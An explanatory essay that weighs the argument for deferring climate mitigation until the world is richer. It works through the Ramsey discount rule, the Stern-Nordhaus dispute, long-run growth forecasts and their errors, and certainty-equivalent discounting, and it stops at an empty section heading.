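# Whether climate mitigation can wait for economic growth

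## The argument for waiting until we are richer

Climate mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions or removing the gases from the air, whereas adaptation means coping with the warming that occurs. Mitigation costs money upfront, but most of the benefit comes decades later, because carbon dioxide can stay in the atmosphere for centuries and the oceans slow the warming it causes. Deciding how much to cut, and how soon, therefore means weighing the costs to one generation against the losses a later one would suffer.

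Economists have disagreed for more than thirty years about how much mitigation should happen early. Some favor deferral, which means deliberately doing less now and more later, mainly because they expect the economy to grow. If output per person keeps rising as it has for generations, people in 2100 will be several times richer than people today and will be able to afford mitigation more easily.

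Defenders of waiting can make their strongest case while accepting that the planet is warming, that this does harm, and that the world must eventually cut emissions deeply. They argue that people today should make the cheap cuts and leave the expensive ones to later generations, who will be richer and so feel the cost far less. On this view, money not spent on mitigation now can go into schools, factories and research, which will make those generations richer still, and they will also have better tools for cutting emissions.

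### Three separate claims

The argument for waiting combines claims about sacrifice, investment and technology. Any of them can be false even if the others are true.

The simplest claim is that a given sacrifice hurts a richer person less. The Oxford economist Wilfred Beckerman made this argument in a 1998 column for Project Syndicate. He assumed growth of 1.5% a year, which he thought cautious after four decades of 2.1% growth. At that rate, people would be 4.4 times as rich after a century. He then used an estimate from the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) that 3 °C of warming would cost 1.5% to 2% of world income. With that loss, people would be about 4.3 times as rich after a century and would reach 4.4 roughly a year later. Beckerman weighed this loss against the cost of restricting energy use in China and India, where people were already poor.

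Beckerman's damage figure now looks low, but a higher one does not defeat his argument. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, put the loss at 3.1% of output for 3 °C of warming and also tried an alternative estimate of 9%. Even with a 9% loss, the descendants Beckerman describes would be about four times richer than people in 1998, having lost about six years of growth. An effective objection has to address whether climate change threatens the growth itself, who receives that growth, or what kinds of harm the percentages leave out.

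The claim about investment is that money not spent on mitigation now could earn a return. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a cost becomes much smaller if people can put it off for twenty years and invest the money in the meantime. Investing about $38 today at 5%, or $31 at 6%, would cover a $100 bill in twenty years. The philosopher Joseph Heath took the idea further in *Climate Change and Growth*, which challenged the common view that people owe their descendants a stable climate but not a growing economy. If people don't owe their descendants growth, Heath argued, the cheapest way to meet their obligation is to let the warming happen and leave their descendants enough money to adapt. This conclusion doesn't follow if people have a duty to pass on growth as well.

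One argument for waiting is that technology will make the same emissions cut cheaper later. In Barrage and Nordhaus's model, bringing net emissions to zero would take 11% of world output at 2020 costs and 2.7% at 2100 costs. Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish political scientist, popularized a version of this argument in books such as *Cool It* (2007), which favors spending on energy research over early deep cuts. The cost of delay depends heavily on whether technology gets cheaper as time passes or because people build and use it.

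Schelling combined these arguments in *What Makes Greenhouse Sense?* (2005), where he gave five reasons why emissions should keep rising for some decades before falling sharply: cheaper technology, the return on invested money, the waste of scrapping power plants with years of life left, the higher incomes of later generations, and better knowledge of what needs doing. He still favored some early action, and wrote in the same article that postponing the cheapest cuts "merely loses time". In a later essay, *Climate Change*, he also rejected waiting for certainty, compared early action to insurance, and listed energy research as urgent.

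### The Ramsey rule

To turn "richer people will mind less" into a number, economists use a discount rate, the yearly rate at which they scale down a future cost or benefit to compare it with one today. At 5%, $100 due in a year counts as $95.24 now. The standard formula for the rate takes its name from Frank Ramsey, a British mathematician who asked in 1928 how much a nation should save. (Later economists derived the formula from his model, as Kemp and Van Doren (2025), in *How Should We Value the Future?*, point out.) It reads:

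r = δ + ηg

The discount rate is r.

Delta (δ) stands for impatience, or how much less a benefit counts merely because it comes later, even if the person who gets it is no richer. With δ at 1.5%, a person's well-being fifty years from now counts for slightly less than half as much as a person's well-being today. Ramsey himself thought any positive value was indefensible. Some economists also use δ for the risk that a catastrophe leaves nobody around to benefit.

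The letter g is per-capita growth, the yearly rise in economic output per person after inflation.

Eta (η) measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with double the income, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. If η is zero, an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone, and growth drops out of the formula.

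Economists cannot observe η directly, so they have inferred it from different countries' income tax schedules and from the share of output that countries give as foreign aid, according to Resources for the Future's *How Should Benefits and Costs Be Discounted in an Intergenerational Context*. They have also asked people in surveys to choose between consuming today and saving for later generations.

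Now suppose that today's emissions will cause $1 trillion of damage a hundred years from now. Set δ at 1.5% and η at 2, and vary only the growth rate:

| Growth per year | How much richer people are in 100 years | Discount rate | Value today of the $1 trillion damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 7.2 times | 5.5% | $4.7 billion |
| 1% | 2.7 times | 3.5% | $32 billion |
| 0% | no richer | 1.5% | $226 billion |

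For the top row the sum is $1 trillion divided by 1.055 to the power of 100. The result is the most that people today should pay to prevent the damage, if they accept the formula and the two settings. The damage is identical in every row. Only the income of the people who suffer it changes, and that alone moves the answer by a factor of 48. (Strictly the factor should be 7.2 squared, about 52. The formula adds yearly percentages where exact compounding would multiply them.)

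The one-percentage-point difference in growth between the top and middle rows changes the result nearly sevenfold. Economists' forecasts of growth over a century differ by about one percentage point.

### Stern, Nordhaus and the policy ramp

The same arithmetic lay behind the best-known dispute in climate economics. In 2006 the British economist Nicholas Stern published a review for the UK government that called for strong, immediate global action. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, responded in 2007 with results from DICE, his integrated assessment model (a computer model that links the economy, emissions, warming and climate damage). His results supported much milder early policy. Kemp and Van Doren recount that Nordhaus attributed the difference to the discount rate, not to any disagreement about the climate.

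| | Nordhaus (2007) | Stern Review (2006) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impatience, δ | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Falling value of money, η | 2 | 1 |
| Growth, g | about 2% | 1.3% |
| Discount rate, r | 5.5% | 1.4% |
| Value today of $1 trillion of damage in 100 years | $4.7 billion | $249 billion |

δ explains only part of the difference between Nordhaus's and Stern's figures, although much of the argument at the time was about it. Changing only δ in Nordhaus's column to Stern's value raises the last figure from $4.7 billion to $18 billion. Changing η as well raises it to $125 billion, and Stern's lower growth forecast accounts for the remaining difference.

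Nordhaus and Stern also disagreed about where such numbers should come from. Nordhaus wanted a rate consistent with the returns people actually get on their investments, since a society that accepts a lower return on mitigation gives up a better investment elsewhere. Stern chose his parameters on ethical grounds, and Nordhaus accused him of taking "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner". But market returns are also flawed, because they reflect how living people with savings choose between spending now and spending later in their own lives. Unborn people have no influence on those returns, and poor people have very little.

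Heath has offered a different defense of a positive δ. Because investment compounds, a generation that gave all its successors equal weight would have to live very austerely for their sake. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, replied that this concern is about how much anyone must give and is no reason to favor nearer recipients over more distant ones. People who want to limit what they owe the world's poor do not do so by giving a Belizean more weight than an Ethiopian because Belize is closer. Tarsney's reply seems stronger, but it does not settle whether mitigation can wait. Even if δ is zero, the argument that future people will be richer remains, because growth accounts for 4 of the 5.5 percentage points in Nordhaus's discount rate and 1.3 of the 1.4 in Stern's.

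The choice of η is a more awkward problem for that argument. With η at 2, a dollar is worth a hundred times as much to someone with a tenth of the income. Tarsney observes that people who use such a value to excuse the present generation are seldom eager to apply it between rich and poor people alive now, which would require enormous transfers. One can oppose those transfers on other grounds, such as a government's special duty to its own citizens. But someone who thinks it absurd to require them has some reason to doubt that η is that high.

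Nordhaus concluded that the best path was a "climate-policy ramp", which starts immediately with modest cuts and a low carbon price and then steadily increases both. Early on, ordinary capital, education and research yield higher returns than deep cuts. Later, as the damage grows and clean technology gets cheaper, mitigation becomes the better investment.

The ramp has since become steeper. DICE-2023, the version that Barrage and Nordhaus published in 2024, has a damage estimate almost twice that of the 2016 version and a near-term discount rate of 4.5%. In the run that best balances costs and benefits, the world avoids 39% of its controllable emissions in 2050 and 84% in 2100. The carbon price rises from about $6 a ton to $115 by 2050, and warming reaches 2.6 °C in 2100, compared with 3.6 °C under current policy.

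For comparison, the model projects that current policies will avoid 10% of emissions in 2050, and that the Paris agreement pledges will avoid 27% if governments keep them and go on tightening them. So the best path in the field's most famous gradualist model now cuts emissions faster than governments have promised. Compared with current policy, that path is worth about $120 trillion in today's terms, and a path that holds warming below 2 °C is worth about $107 trillion. By this reckoning, cutting emissions fast enough to meet the 2 °C limit costs about $12 trillion more than the best path, a tenth of the cost of staying on the present course. With a constant discount rate of 2%, the 2 °C limit passes the cost-benefit test.

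These runs assume that every country takes part at a single carbon price. Barrage and Nordhaus describe that assumption as highly optimistic, and actual emissions cuts would cost more.

### Whether anyone would pay the compensation

Kemp and Van Doren illustrate the investment claim with an example in which climate change will do $100 trillion of damage in a hundred years and spending $10 trillion today would prevent it. If the $10 trillion is invested at 3% instead, it grows to more than $190 trillion, which is more than enough to make good the damage. At 2% it grows to only about $70 trillion, so prevention is the better choice. The break-even return is about 2.3%.

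This is sound as a comparison of two investments, but the alternative to mitigation is usually not an investment. If a government drops a carbon tax, households and firms keep the money and spend most of it. Suppose they invest a quarter of the $10 trillion at 3% and consume the rest. After a century, the investment is worth $48 trillion, less than half of the damage, so the comparison now favors mitigation at the same interest rate that favored waiting.

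Someone also has to keep the fund going. Kemp and Van Doren cite the IPCC's observation that no safe assets last as long as climate impacts, and they doubt that anyone could find a way to carry wealth securely across centuries. Each generation in between could spend the money. Cowen wrote in *Caring about the Distant Future* that political horizons often reach no further than the next election. Lawrence Summers and Richard Zeckhauser argued in *Policymaking for Posterity* that a policy for the distant future should anticipate its effects on other investments and on how later generations behave. A climate fund, for example, might displace saving that parents would have done anyway.

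The money also has to reach the people whom warming harms. Schelling took this more seriously than most. In an encyclopedia entry for Econlib, he imagined rich countries spending $200 billion a year on mitigation to benefit poor countries fifty years later. He guessed that the poor countries would ask for the money immediately to spend on development, which he thought was their best protection. In his 2005 article, he noted that Singapore has almost no malaria even though it has the same climate as Malaysia.

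Schelling's proposal is a serious alternative to mitigation, and it requires a lot from rich countries. A government that skips the carbon tax and sends no money abroad is not following his advice. He also saw limits to what money could repair. If the West Antarctic ice sheet collapsed, he wrote, dikes might save Manhattan but could not save Bangladesh, where tens of millions of people would have to migrate or die.

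### Harms that do not shrink as people grow richer

The case of Bangladesh suggests that the formula leaves something out. The term ηg discounts future harm because losing a given amount of money hurts a richer person less. Tarsney objects that several of the worst harms from climate change are not losses of money spread over a rich population. A death takes everything from one person, and growing wealth does not make it less bad for that person or their family. People also pay more to avoid an early death as they get richer. He argues much the same for wild places and species. Their supply cannot grow with the economy and few things can replace them, so each remaining one may become more valuable as the world gets richer.

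An economist can meet part of this objection by letting the money value of a life saved rise with income. If both grow at 2% a year and the discount rate stays at Nordhaus's 5.5%, future lives are discounted at about 3.5% a year. A death a century from now then counts for about one thirtieth of a death today, rather than less than one two-hundredth. This is better, but few people would endorse one thirtieth if asked plainly.

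*The mortality cost of carbon* (2021) adds deaths from heat and cold to the DICE model. One of its measures counts the deaths that extra emissions cause, without converting them to money or discounting them. Finding the best carbon price still requires both steps.

Another problem is that g is an average. The rule treats the future as one person with the world's mean income, but the people whom droughts and floods hurt most may be poor even in a rich century. Schelling (2000), in *Intergenerational and International Discounting*, argued that developed countries would bear the cost of cutting emissions for at least fifty years, while the benefits would go to people in countries that were then undeveloped. Mitigation would then move money from richer people to poorer ones, the opposite of what the argument for waiting assumes.

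Tarsney illustrates the same idea with two future people, one living in 50 years and the other in 100, who each consume half as much as today's donor. With η at 1, a dollar is worth twice as much to either of them as to the donor. A discount rate would have to be −1.4% a year for the nearer person and −0.7% for the more distant one to give that result. The rates differ only because the waiting times do. The dollar's value depends on how poor the recipients are, and time is a bad proxy for that.

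Future wealth still matters. If the average Bangladeshi in 2100 is as rich as a Singaporean is today, far fewer Bangladeshis will die in floods and heat waves, and those who lose only income will bear the loss more easily. But the argument for waiting is strongest for damage to things that money can buy.

### A planned delay and a habit of delay

A ramp like Nordhaus's is a plan that attaches emissions cuts and carbon prices to dates, so an observer in 2050 can check whether the world has avoided 39% of its emissions. Procrastination looks similar in any single year, since little happens now in either case, but the procrastinator decides afresh each year and keeps choosing to wait.

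Tarsney quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume on how this happens. When an action was a year away, Hume always resolved to choose the greater good, but as the time approached, the smaller and closer good tempted him and he struggled to keep his resolution. Economists now call this present bias, which means giving extra weight to immediate costs. A constant discount rate does not produce such reversals. If cutting emissions in 2050 is the better choice as seen from today, it is still the better choice in 2049, provided the facts have not changed.

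The argument from growth is easy to misuse in this way because it can be repeated indefinitely. People in 2050 will be able to point to the still richer people of 2100. The Cato Institute's *Cleaning Our Mess* (2022) already applies it to 2200, when a 16.5% loss of income would fall on people made richer by two more centuries of growth. According to the Mises Institute, Beckerman wrote in 2002 that delaying action by several years made "a negligible difference". That may be true of any one delay of several years, but more than twenty years have passed, and Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that policy was avoiding only about 5% of the world's emissions in 2020. This is consistent with procrastination by governments but does not prove it, since each of them also had an interest in letting others pay.

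Schelling's 2005 version sits somewhere in between. He expected a sharp turn downward after some decades and gave no date for it.

### Four conditions

For deferral to leave people better off, four things have to be true.

1. **The growth arrives.** In the worked example, a century without growth makes the same damage 48 times more important today.
2. **It arrives where the damage is worst.** That applies to places, since a high world average does little for a farmer whose own country has stayed poor. It applies equally to possible futures: if the worst warming comes together with weak growth, the people who most need to be rich will not be.
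3. **Delay does not raise the cost too much.** A later generation can be four times richer and still get a bad bargain if the job has become five times as expensive, or if part of the damage is by then beyond repair.
4. **The richer society pays.** It has to make the cuts that its predecessors left to it, or hand over the compensation. The Ramsey rule has no bearing on this. It converts a future payment into today's money on the assumption that somebody makes the payment.

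## Forecasting growth over a century

World output per person grew by 2.07% a year between 1950 and 2024, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). At that rate, the average person was about 4.6 times as rich by the end of the period. The argument for waiting depends on growth continuing at close to that rate for most of another century. If growth is half as fast, later generations will still be richer, but by much less than the people who delayed mitigation had counted on.

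Nobody can check a ninety-year forecast in time to use it, but we can examine how forecasters arrive at their numbers and how accurate their shorter forecasts have been.

### Expert surveys and statistical models

Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, used two methods to forecast growth. They asked a panel of economists for best guesses and ranges. They also used a statistical technique that leaves out the business cycle, measures how much growth has drifted over longer periods, and projects a similar amount of drift into the future. Their main estimate was median growth of 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

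An error of 1.1 percentage points in annual growth compounds into a large difference in income. Over ninety years, growth of 2.1% a year multiplies income by 6.5. Growth one standard deviation lower, at 1.0%, multiplies it by 2.4, and growth one standard deviation higher, at 3.2%, multiplies it by 17. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a one in six chance that growth will be below 1.0%, and about a 3% chance that people in 2100 will be no richer than people were in 2010. Because growth affects the discount rate, this uncertainty also applies to the present value of future climate damage.

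In the press release *Uncertainty in long-run economic growth likely points toward greater emissions* (2018), Nordhaus said that growth prospects are good but the uncertainties are "much greater than people realize". He and his colleagues worried about fast growth as well as slow. They estimated a more than 35% chance that greenhouse gas concentrations would exceed those in the most severe standard scenario, because a richer world would burn more fuel if governments did nothing. That figure now looks too high, because cheaper alternatives have partly replaced coal, but the wide range of income forecasts does not depend on it.

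A world average also hides how growth is distributed among countries. Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, fitted a model to 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. The model has a shared frontier, which the rich countries set, and a gap between each country and that frontier. Some gaps close so slowly that a century may be too short to see any change. A few of the 2,000 possible futures the model generates are extreme, with growth averaging below −1% or above 5% a year until 2300. No country in the historical data has averaged below −1% or above 3% a year over a century.

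Rennert, Prest, Pizer and their co-authors (2021) used expert judgment to narrow the range of these futures. They interviewed ten specialists on growth for about two hours each. Each expert first gave ranges for eleven quantities the interviewers already knew, which showed whether that expert's ranges were wide enough. The experts then gave percentiles for output per person in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. Most expected growth to be slower than over the past hundred years. They named climate change most often as a potential cause of very low growth, followed by world conflict, natural catastrophes and global health crises.

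The team then changed the probabilities of the 2,000 statistical futures to match the survey. The weight moved from entirely on the historical record in 2030 to entirely on the experts from 2200 onward, so the experts' share in 2100 was about 41%. The team also dropped one expert, whose answers allowed for the end of civilization and distorted the combined range. That is defensible for a study meant to inform ordinary regulation, but it means the published range excludes futures with that kind of catastrophe.

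### Scenario models

Most climate research uses scenarios instead of either method, especially five storylines called the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, or SSPs. For example, the world turns toward sustainability in SSP1, countries retreat into rivalry in SSP3, and they grow fast on fossil fuels in SSP5.

To turn a storyline into income figures, modelers start with an equation for what an economy can produce. In *GDP Projections under the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, Crespo Cuaresma and Zellmann (2024) use an equation based on the capital stock and the number of workers by age and education. Productivity in each country depends on how educated its workers are and how far it lags behind the leaders. They estimated these relationships from 171 countries between 1970 and 2019, then fed in each storyline's population and schooling, along with an assumption about how quickly institutions in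 poor countries come to resemble those in rich ones.

The resulting projection is a smooth line with no probability attached. *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy* (Liu and McKibbin, 2025) explains that this is deliberate. Short-run forecasters try to predict what will happen and compare their numbers with the outcome. Over several decades, the margins of error become too wide to be useful, so modelers instead work out what would follow from a given set of assumptions. They leave out large technological and political shocks because they have no good way to choose which ones to include. Liu and McKibbin say such a projection should be judged by whether it leads to sensible decisions, not by its accuracy.

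That is a reasonable defense of scenarios as a planning tool, but it doesn't support postponing mitigation, because the case for postponing depends on the income actually arriving. Leaving out shocks also tends to bias projections upward, since the largest shocks have mostly been bad. Buhaug and Vestby (2019), in *On Growth Projections in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, objected that poor countries have never grown in the smooth, converging way that the SSPs assume, and that even the pessimistic scenarios are therefore too optimistic. Rennert's team reached much the same view using a different method. Their median path for world growth is only slightly above SSP3, and the SSPs don't cover many of the slower paths in their range.

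### How the forecasts have done

Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues (2020), in *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth*, compared the scenarios from the IPCC's fifth assessment report and the newer SSPs with what happened between 2005 and 2017. All of the scenarios were baselines, which assume no climate policy. Their population projections were close to the actual figures. Most of the older scenarios overestimated growth in output per person in every region except Asia, and all of the SSPs overestimated it in every region. This was the main reason most of the scenarios also overestimated emissions.

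When Burgess's team left out the financial crisis years of 2008 and 2009, the error almost disappeared for the rich OECD countries and shrank a good deal for the former Soviet countries, but it hardly changed elsewhere. Growth in the developing regions had fallen short by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points a year for twelve years, enough to leave incomes 11% to 30% below the projected level. The timing of the shortfalls suggested other causes, such as the Arab Spring, the war in Syria and Venezuela's inflation crisis.

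A region that grew one percentage point a year more slowly than its original scenario from 2005 to 2020 would have to grow 0.75 points a year faster than the scenario to catch up by 2040, or 0.19 points a year faster to catch up by 2100. Burgess and colleagues thought that catching up was unlikely by 2040 but possible by 2100 if growth is strong. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, who did not take part in the study, told Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, that it was hard to know whether the shortfall would continue.

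Twelve years is a short test, and partly a test of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), because the SSPs took their growth rates up to 2018 largely from its forecasts. Other forecasters were also too optimistic. *The Growth Forecast Puzzle* (Kose, Ohnsorge and Sugawara, 2019) examined a regular survey of professional forecasters covering 38 economies that produce about 90% of world output. Forecasts of growth six to ten years ahead were too high by 1.2 percentage points on average, and forecasts three years ahead by 0.7. Forecasts of world growth made ten years earlier were too high for every year from 2008 to 2018 except 2010. Forecasters also tended to become more optimistic after a run of good years, shortly before their forecasts were most wrong.

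Part of this bias arises because recessions tend to be larger than booms, as Burgess and colleagues note. If an economy grows by 3% in nine years out of ten and shrinks by 4% in the tenth, a forecaster who predicts 3% every year will usually be right but will overestimate average growth, which is 2.3%.

Simple statistical methods do better, at least at estimating how uncertain their forecasts are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2026) tested six of them on long runs of data from several countries. At horizons of 10 and 25 years, the better methods were reasonably well calibrated: outcomes fell inside the predicted range about as often as they should have. This is some reason to trust wide ranges like the one Christensen and colleagues published. It is weaker evidence about 2100, because reliable records cover too few separate ninety-year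 periods for a proper test.

In 2023, Burgess and another group of colleagues published their own forecast in *Multidecadal dynamics project slow 21st-century economic growth and income convergence*. They started from the historical pattern that a region's growth first speeds up and then slows down as the region gets richer. A small set of equations fitted to this pattern and a much larger existing model called International Futures both projected slow growth for the rest of the century, with poor countries catching up slowly. The results resembled SSP4, the storyline about persistent inequality. The team suggested that SSP4, which researchers had treated as a bad case for growth, might be a best case.

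The team tested its equations by calculating what they would have predicted from 1980 onward. For broad income groups, the equations were more accurate than the IMF's short-term forecasts of growth in the 2010s, although both were too optimistic about the poorest countries. This is encouraging, but the comparison is not quite fair because the team already knew how the 2010s had gone when it chose the pattern. In *Study suggests 21st century economic growth will be slower than expected* (2023), his university's announcement, Burgess said that the slower-growing world he was describing would still be richer than today's, and more equal across countries.

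Crespo Cuaresma and Zellmann have since lowered the SSP projections of average income too, in all five scenarios. The new population projections include less schooling, productivity rises more slowly, and poor countries take longer to catch up.

### Whether economies recover what they lose

Recessions matter to a forecast for 2100 if they lower output permanently. Forecasters who draw smooth growth lines implicitly assume that an economy always returns to its old trend, so a bad year in 2009 would not affect output by 2030, let alone by the end of the century.

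Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, followed output in a large set of rich and poor countries after financial crises and political upheavals. They found that growth usually resumed, but output often did not return to its earlier trend, and most of the loss remained ten years later.

A country that had a crisis every fifteen years and permanently lost 5% of its output each time would be 26% poorer after ninety years and six crises than it would have been without them. That is the same as losing a third of a percentage point of growth every year. A forecaster needs to subtract this loss from a scenario in which every year is normal, but not from a forecast based on a long historical average, which already includes past crises.

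One objection to Cerra and Saxena is that crises often follow booms. If reckless lending had pushed output above what the country could sustain, the crisis only exposed that the old trend could not last. This matters a great deal for deciding what caused the loss but less for forecasting, because either way the growth rate before the crisis was a bad guide to what came after.

In *Growing, Shrinking, and Long Run Economic Performance* (2017), Stephen Broadberry and John Wallis applied the idea to annual data from as early as the thirteenth century. They split long-run growth into how often and how much an economy grows, and how often and how much it shrinks. A country that grows by 5% in six years out of ten and shrinks by 5% in the other four averages 1% growth a year. A country that grows by only 3% in nine years out of ten and shrinks by 2% in the tenth averages 2.5%. Broadberry and Wallis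 found that countries became rich mainly by shrinking less often and less severely, while growth in their good years typically slowed.

If that is right, a few years of rapid growth in a poor country are weak evidence of what its income will be in 2100. That income would depend more on whether its institutions can prevent large losses from wars, bad governments and financial panics. This view also fits Burgess's finding that the forecast errors outside the rich world came from upheavals that had little to do with the 2008 crisis.

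### Growth by addition

All of these forecasts treat growth as a percentage, which assumes that each year's improvement builds on everything before it. In *Additive Growth* (2022), Thomas Philippon argued instead that total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital cannot explain, rises by a roughly constant amount each year. In his comparisons, straight lines predicted later productivity better than exponential curves did.

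The two assumptions are hard to tell apart at first. Starting from 100, here is what they imply:

| Years from now | Adding 2 a year | Growing by 2% a year | Growth rate if adding 2 a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 2.0% |
| 30 | 160 | 181 | 1.25% |
| 60 | 220 | 328 | 0.9% |
| 90 | 280 | 594 | 0.7% |

After ninety years the compounding economy is more than twice as productive as the additive one, even though neither has suffered a setback. These figures are for productivity. Income should rise somewhat faster, because a more productive economy also accumulates more capital. In a standard growth model where capital earns a third of income, productivity of 280 would bring income to about 470.

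*Real GDP per capita since 1870* (2012) makes a similar claim about income itself. It found no reliable upward trend in the yearly gains of thirteen rich economies, including the United States. If this is taken to mean that the gains stayed the same size throughout, it is hard to reconcile with the American record.

### The American record

Output per person in the United States has grown at a stable rate of around 2% a year for the past 150 years, as Liu and McKibbin note. That is an almost twentyfold increase. If output per person had instead risen by the same absolute amount every year, the same increase would have required growth of about 12% in the first year, which did not happen.

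Philippon answers that the yearly addition occasionally gets bigger, and he dates one such break in the United States to around 1930, as electricity spread through industry. Liu and McKibbin cite a related explanation for the steady 2%, that a new technology with uses across the whole economy has come along every few decades. On this reading, the smooth American curve is a series of straight lines, each steeper than the one before. Someone forecasting to 2100 then has to guess whether the line will steepen again, with only a few past examples to go on.

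The United States is also the best counterexample to Cerra and Saxena. Its output per person fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933 but was back on its pre-1929 trend by the early 1940s. War production strongly influenced the timing, but output did not fall permanently below that trend when the war ended. So even an enormous loss need not be permanent. After 2008, however, American output fell below its earlier trend and stayed there.

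The United States has led the world in technology for most of this period, so its growth is a fair guide to how fast the frontier moves, but we can infer little from it about whether other countries will keep up. Liu and McKibbin report that since 1960 output per person has risen about fourfold in high-income countries and nearly tenfold in upper-middle-income ones, but has hardly moved in low-income ones. These groups are based on income in 2024, which exaggerates the contrast, since a country that failed to grow is more likely to be in the bottom group. Liu and McKibbin also cite a research review that found no evidence of poor countries in general catching up with rich ones.

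### Current official outlooks

In April 2026 the IMF projected world growth of 3.1% for that year and 3.2% for 2027, and expected medium-term growth to stay near that rate, slower than in the past. Its October outlook kept the 2026 figure and raised 2027 to 3.4%, according to Hou (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. World population is growing by a little under 1% a year, so these rates of total output growth amount to slightly more than 2% per person, close to the average since 1950.

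Liu and McKibbin surveyed growth studies and found general agreement that growth per person will keep slowing in the coming decades as populations age, investment weakens, education levels off and technology advances more slowly. The studies' projections are mostly similar for rich countries but vary widely for poor ones. Liu and McKibbin's own projections run to 2050.

Guillemette (2025), in *New OECD long-run scenarios focus on the trade-off between carbon mitigation*, described projections for 139 countries up to 2100. In these projections, which include a middling estimate of climate damage, growth in potential output per person (what economies can produce at normal capacity) falls from about 2% a year today to 1¼% by 2050 and then stays roughly level. If the decline to 2050 is gradual, people in 2100 will be about 2.8 times as rich as people in 2025, compared with 4.4 times if growth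 stayed at 2%.

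## Allowing for slow growth and for climate damage that causes it

Forecasts of growth to 2100 differ widely. Applying the Ramsey rule to the average forecast alone, which is the simplest approach, undervalues damage in the distant future and so makes waiting look better than it is.

### Averaging over growth futures

If there is an even chance that growth will be 2% a year or zero for the whole century, average growth is 1%. Impatience (δ) is still 1.5%, and η, which measures how quickly extra money loses value, is still 2. Using that average gives a discount rate of 3.5%, so the $1 trillion of damage due in a hundred years has a present value of $32 billion.

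But the two possible growth rates are 2% and zero. If growth is 2%, preventing the damage is worth $4.7 billion today. If growth is zero, it is worth $226 billion. The average of these two values is about $115 billion, more than three times the value calculated using the average growth rate of 1%.

The gap comes from compounding. Moving from 1% growth to 2% lowers the present value by $27 billion, while moving from 1% to zero raises it by $194 billion. The average therefore depends almost entirely on damage in the poor future. If climate change did no harm in the rich future, the average would fall only from $115 billion to $113 billion.

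We can still express the answer as a single discount rate. Discounting $1 trillion to $115 billion over a hundred years takes a rate of 2.2%, which economists call the certainty-equivalent rate. In general, for a period of t years, it is the rate R that satisfies:

1/(1 + R)^t = the average of 1/(1 + r)^t over the possible discount rates r

In this example, R is 3.3% over ten years, 2.6% over fifty, 2.2% over a hundred and 1.9% over two hundred. It keeps falling toward 1.5%, the rate in the no-growth future. Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, argued in 1998 that the right rate for the very distant future is close to the lowest rate that might turn out to be correct. Over such long periods, the higher rates discount benefits to almost nothing, so the futures with those rates add little to the average present value.

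### Why the uncertainty has to last

In the example, a single coin toss sets the growth rate for a century. If the coin were tossed again every year, good and bad years would mostly cancel, and the present value would be $33 billion, barely more than the $32 billion from average growth. The economist Christian Gollier stressed in his work on discounting that the certainty-equivalent rate falls with time only if uncertainty about growth persists.

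Prest (2023), in *Disentangling the Roles of Growth Uncertainty, Discounting, and the Climate Beta*, shows how much uncertainty about long-run growth depends on whether growth is independent from year to year. If it is, and each year's growth has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, average growth over a century has a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. We would then know average growth over the next three hundred years about seventeen times more precisely than growth next year. Prest finds this hard to believe, and the evidence supports him. Both the statistical projections of Müller, Stock and Watson and the expert survey by Rennert's team show wide uncertainty about growth that lasts for centuries.

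If average growth over the whole period follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ, the certainty-equivalent rate has a simple formula:

R = δ + ηm − ½η²σ²t

The formula comes from a standard property of the bell curve. If x has mean m and standard deviation σ, the average of e^(ax) is e^(am + ½a²σ²). Setting a to −ηt gives the average discount factor, and taking logarithms gives R. The first two terms are the Ramsey rule at average growth. The last term is the deduction for uncertainty, which grows the further ahead we look.

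With Christensen and colleagues' forecast of 2.1% growth and a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the discount rate over ninety years is about 3.5% rather than 5.7%. Damage ninety years away then counts about seven times as much. The same formula gives a negative rate after roughly 235 years, because a bell curve leaves some chance that the economy will shrink for centuries. Results that far out depend on the tail of the curve, which we know least about.

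Newell, Pizer and Prest (2022), in *A Discounting Rule for the Social Cost of Carbon*, looked for values of δ and η that avoid this problem and also fit market evidence. Many pairs give the same near-term discount rate. At 2% growth, a δ of 1% with an η of 1 gives 3%, and so does a δ of zero with an η of 1.5. When growth is uncertain, the two pairs give different long-term rates, because a higher η makes the certainty-equivalent rate fall faster over time. Evidence on how fast that rate falls can therefore identify η.

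They took that evidence from interest rates. A statistical model fitted to data from 1900 to 2017 simulated many possible paths for future rates, which implied a path for the certainty-equivalent rate through 2300. They then applied different values of δ and η to the 2,000 growth futures from Müller and colleagues, and looked for the pair that best fit that path while matching a chosen rate for the first ten years. With a rate of 2% for those ten years, the best fit was r = 0.1% + 1.25g. With 3%, it was r = 0.8% + 1.53g.

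With an even chance of 2% or zero growth, the second rule values the $1 trillion of damage at about $240 billion, compared with about $100 billion at average growth. The method is less precise than the decimals suggest. When Newell and colleagues used five other models of interest rates, the value of η that went with a 3% starting rate ranged from 0.68 to 1.34. Another drawback is that the method relies on market returns, which unborn people cannot influence.

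### Whether damage is worst when people are rich

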